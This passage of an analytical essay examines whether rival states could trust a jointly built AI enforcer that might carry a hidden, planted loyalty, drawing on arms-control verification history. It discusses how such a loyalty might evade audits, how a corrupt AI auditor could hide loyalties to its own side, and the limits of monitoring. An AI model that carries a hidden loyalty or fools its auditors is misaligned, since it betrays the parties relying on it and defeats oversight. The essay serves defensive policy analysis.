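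A slight bias toward North in the enforcer's ordinary rulings resembles that kind of violation. It does limited harm in any one year, and the evidence accumulates. If each biased ruling had a 30 per cent chance of exposing North, five would have an 83 per cent chance. An enforcer that betrays South once, in a border crisis, gives South only one chance to notice. If the betrayal brings North a decisive victory, later discovery does North very little harm, so L is close to zero and only detection before the victory can deter the betrayal.

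The SALT test can still be useful if the builders apply it to the consequences of a false ruling. To benefit from a false ruling, North has to do something under its cover, such as training a new model or building weapons, and that takes time. Suppose North needs 60 days to gain a decisive lead. If South can discover the violation by its own means within 20 days and can still respond, the betrayal is serious but reversible. If South needs 90 days, or has given up its own satellites and analysts because the enforcer made them seem unnecessary, the betrayal is irreversible.

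South should therefore keep enough independent intelligence to notice a large violation, and enough power to respond to one. This makes the enforcer less valuable, since part of its purpose was to let both sides stop watching and arming against each other. This safeguard also becomes less reliable if AI progress speeds up, because North might then need only a few days.

### False accusations

The calculation for a clean result assumed that the checks never accuse an innocent party. Suppose instead that a check catches half of all planted loyalties but also raises an alarm about one honest enforcer in ten. The probability that an alarm is correct is

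qd ÷ [qd + (1 − q)f]

where f is the rate of false alarms. With q at 30 per cent, the alarm is right 68 per cent of the time. With q at 5 per cent, it is right only 21 per cent of the time, so most accusations would be false.

Adding checks makes this worse. Three independent checks of this kind would flag 27 per cent of honest enforcers at least once. With q at 5 per cent, fewer than 15 per cent of flagged enforcers would have a hidden loyalty.

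False alarms also weaken deterrence, because North risks punishment even if it behaves. The threshold rises to

d > (G + fL) ÷ (G + L)

or from 50 to 55 per cent when G equals L and f is 10 per cent.

Governments may also disagree about what the evidence means. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements, and the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Vague rules contribute to such disagreements. SALT II, for example, let each side encrypt the signals from its test missiles except where this impeded verification. SIPRI's *Verification* calls this criterion poorly defined, and in January 1984 Reagan included encryption in a public list of alleged Soviet violations.

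The builders should therefore agree before training begins on what counts as proof of a planted loyalty, such as a meaningless phrase that reverses a verdict or data that was used in training but is missing from the declared record. If the evidence is weaker, South could have the right to demand a replacement component without accusing anyone.

That right needs a limit. If the only penalty for a suspicious contribution is having to submit another, L is nearly zero and North can keep trying. Even if South rejected 90 per cent of poisoned contributions, North would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through in ten tries. The builders might allow each side a few replacements without blame and treat any more as grounds for leaving the project.

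### When one side has better auditors

Even with equal access to the enforcer, the two sides probably won't be equally good at finding hidden loyalties, so one would be more exposed than the other. Suppose North's auditors would catch 90 per cent of loyalties that South planted, while South's would catch 30 per cent of North's. If G equals L, South would be deterred and North wouldn't. If each side initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the other had planted a loyalty, clean audits would lower North's estimate to 4 per cent and South's to 23 per cent.

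Arms control drew a similar complaint. The United States and the Soviet Union checked treaties largely with their own satellites and listening stations. Most other states could not afford these, and many wanted international verification instead. In 1977 several equatorial countries refused to accept the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as the final answer on the use of space, partly because developing countries had lacked adequate scientific advice when others drafted it. Small states bound by the enforcer could raise the same objection to an audit they had no means of judging.

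North has some reason to help South improve its audits, because South might otherwise refuse to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. They also warn that joint research can advance a rival's capabilities or expose secrets. If North gives South its audit tools, North will know what those tools miss, so South would need to develop some of its own methods or hire outside auditors whose work North couldn't see.

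If South can't close the gap, it should rely more on protections that don't depend on skill at auditing, such as its veto over data sources and its right to order inspections.

### Auditors that are AI systems

AI agents already do much of the work in audits, and they could have hidden loyalties too. Banerjee expects that several states will have covert access to insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own. North might corrupt South's auditor before the audit begins, so South would need a second auditor to check the first.

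South can partly escape this regress by treating the auditor's discoveries differently from its reassurances. If the auditor reports a biased ruling, people can rerun the case themselves rather than trust the auditor, but they have to trust it if it reports finding nothing. A corrupt auditor can therefore lower d, but it can't easily make a reproducible false accusation.

Several auditors from different developers would help if they didn't share a loyalty or blind spots. South could also test them on enforcers with planted loyalties. An auditor working for North might pass by reporting every loyalty except those to North, so South should plant some of those too, and disguise those tests as well as it can. The auditor might still recognise them.

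Harack and colleagues describe the related problem of how to check the checkers. North would want to inspect the program that audits the enforcer, in case that program steals secrets or invents faults. They propose letting both sides examine the checking equipment and code while keeping some of the test material secret. Automated checks are somewhat harder for the inspecting side to trust, they write, but human inspectors might remember secrets they weren't supposed to learn. Joint builders have fewer secrets from each other within the project, so they can let people read much more of what the agents find.

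### The case for the defenders

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives one main reason for optimism. Unlike misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals by accident, a hidden loyalty serves somebody in particular, which gives investigators a place to start. The paper proposes a research agenda, so "addressable" means that researchers could make progress on defences, not that adequate defences already exist.

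Banerjee extends this into a broader argument that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. There might be only about 25 principals worth giving high priority, or between 500 and 2,000 counting every technical insider. This is his strongest point for an enforcer, because South can start with one suspected principal.

He also suggests that defenders could imitate the attack, study the traces it leaves, and look for those traces elsewhere. He calls this a weak claim, because it shows only that a method of planting a loyalty might come with a way to detect it. The approach also assumes that the defender is at least as capable as the attacker and has as much computing power. That would be roughly true of two equal rivals, but not of a small state or a builder that had fallen behind.

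Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so Banerjee proposes having them check one another's work. The builders would have only one enforcer, but each could have its own models review the enforcer's rulings. People could use disagreements to decide which rulings to examine, though a disagreement wouldn't prove a hidden loyalty, because honest models also disagree about ambiguous readings.

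Two of Banerjee's other arguments fit a company much better than a joint project. He expects attackers to direct automated AI researchers in ordinary language, so a company could catch them by monitoring what people write to those systems. But North could give such instructions at home, in a laboratory that South never sees. He also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because a company can dismiss a guilty employee and help prosecute him. South can't dismiss North, although it can leave the project, and he acknowledges that states are harder to deter.

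His comparison with misalignment also offers limited comfort, because misalignment may be extremely hard to prevent. He acknowledges that hidden loyalties are not easy to defend against, and doubts that AI companies have the necessary monitoring and security in place. His goal is deterrence, which requires a credible response as well as a credible chance of detection. Two nuclear powers would find the response harder to arrange than a company would.

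### Doubts about machines that both sides can trust

Sceptics doubt that rivals will ever have computers both can trust. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification in general, but they know of no existing system that lets an operator prove exactly and completely what it computed while keeping those computations secret. They think existing hardware could come close, although advanced chips would still be difficult to inspect.

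These doubts matter less if each side uses its own machines, both to rerun the training and to compare rulings. But if the penalty is to cut off a supply of chips or shut down a data centre, some device has to carry out the order, and both sides have to trust that it will. That device could be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty about a model's integrity may be unattainable. They recommend monitoring its behaviour in use and blocking malicious actions, along with better security and audits, but consider all of these defences significantly underdeveloped. Monitoring would suit an enforcer that writes code or operates equipment, but it would be less effective against a plausible but false ruling, because recognising one may require as much judgement as the enforcer has.

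The most serious doubt is political. Krass, in *Conclusion*, traces most problems of verification to a contradiction: two states negotiate limits on weapons while trying to keep their threats against each other credible. He finds no general answer to how much verification is enough, and observes that political relations change attitudes to verification much more easily than verification improves relations. If he is right, better audits might not persuade governments determined to distrust each other, and friendlier governments might accept weaker audits.

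### Compared with having no enforcer

When a senator asked Harold Brown whether his fidelity to his wife was merely adequate, he replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Similarly, whether South should tolerate a 4 per cent chance of betrayal by the enforcer depends on what it would face without the agreement.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two powers each control 10 units of resources. If they race to build advanced AI, the winner ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000. Each power values resources by their order of magnitude, so going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each is equally likely to win, the race is worth the same to either power as a guaranteed 100 units.

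The example can be extended to an enforcer that might betray South. Let x be the chance of betrayal, which would leave South with 1 unit, and let p be South's chance of winning a race. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, South should prefer the deal when

(1 − x) × log 5,000 > p × log 10,000

| South's chance of winning a race | Highest acceptable chance of betrayal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 13% |
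| 90% | 3% |

If South thought it had an even chance of winning, it should accept the 18 per cent risk that remained after a clean result at d = 50 per cent. If it thought its chance was 80 per cent, it should refuse that risk but accept the 4 per cent that remained at d = 90 per cent. If it thought its chance was 90 per cent, it should refuse both. The power that thinks it is ahead therefore needs much better verification than the one that thinks it is behind. If both overestimate their chances, they may reject an enforcer that would have benefited them both.

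The example makes the enforcer look better than it may be, because the only alternative is an all-or-nothing race. North and South might instead sign a narrower treaty and rely on human inspectors. Suppose this had a 90 per cent chance of preserving the even split and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a race at even odds. South should then accept an enforcer only if the chance of betrayal was below about 5 per cent. A false sense of security could also leave South worse off than an open race would, because in a race South would be on its guard.

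Forethought is more hopeful than not that two great powers could enforce such a deal, perhaps through a jointly built third party whose motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The experiments on planted behaviours give little reason to think verification would be easy. But Forethought also makes the weaker claim that the parties don't need to be certain a deal will work if it is attractive enough, especially if they can recover what they staked.

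The rivals could limit the stake by signing for a fixed term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. A fixed term would limit how long a corrupt enforcer could do harm and let South leave on a set date without accusing anyone. But as that date approached, each side would have a reason to race for a stronger position in the next negotiation, just when the enforcer's power to restrain them was about to end.
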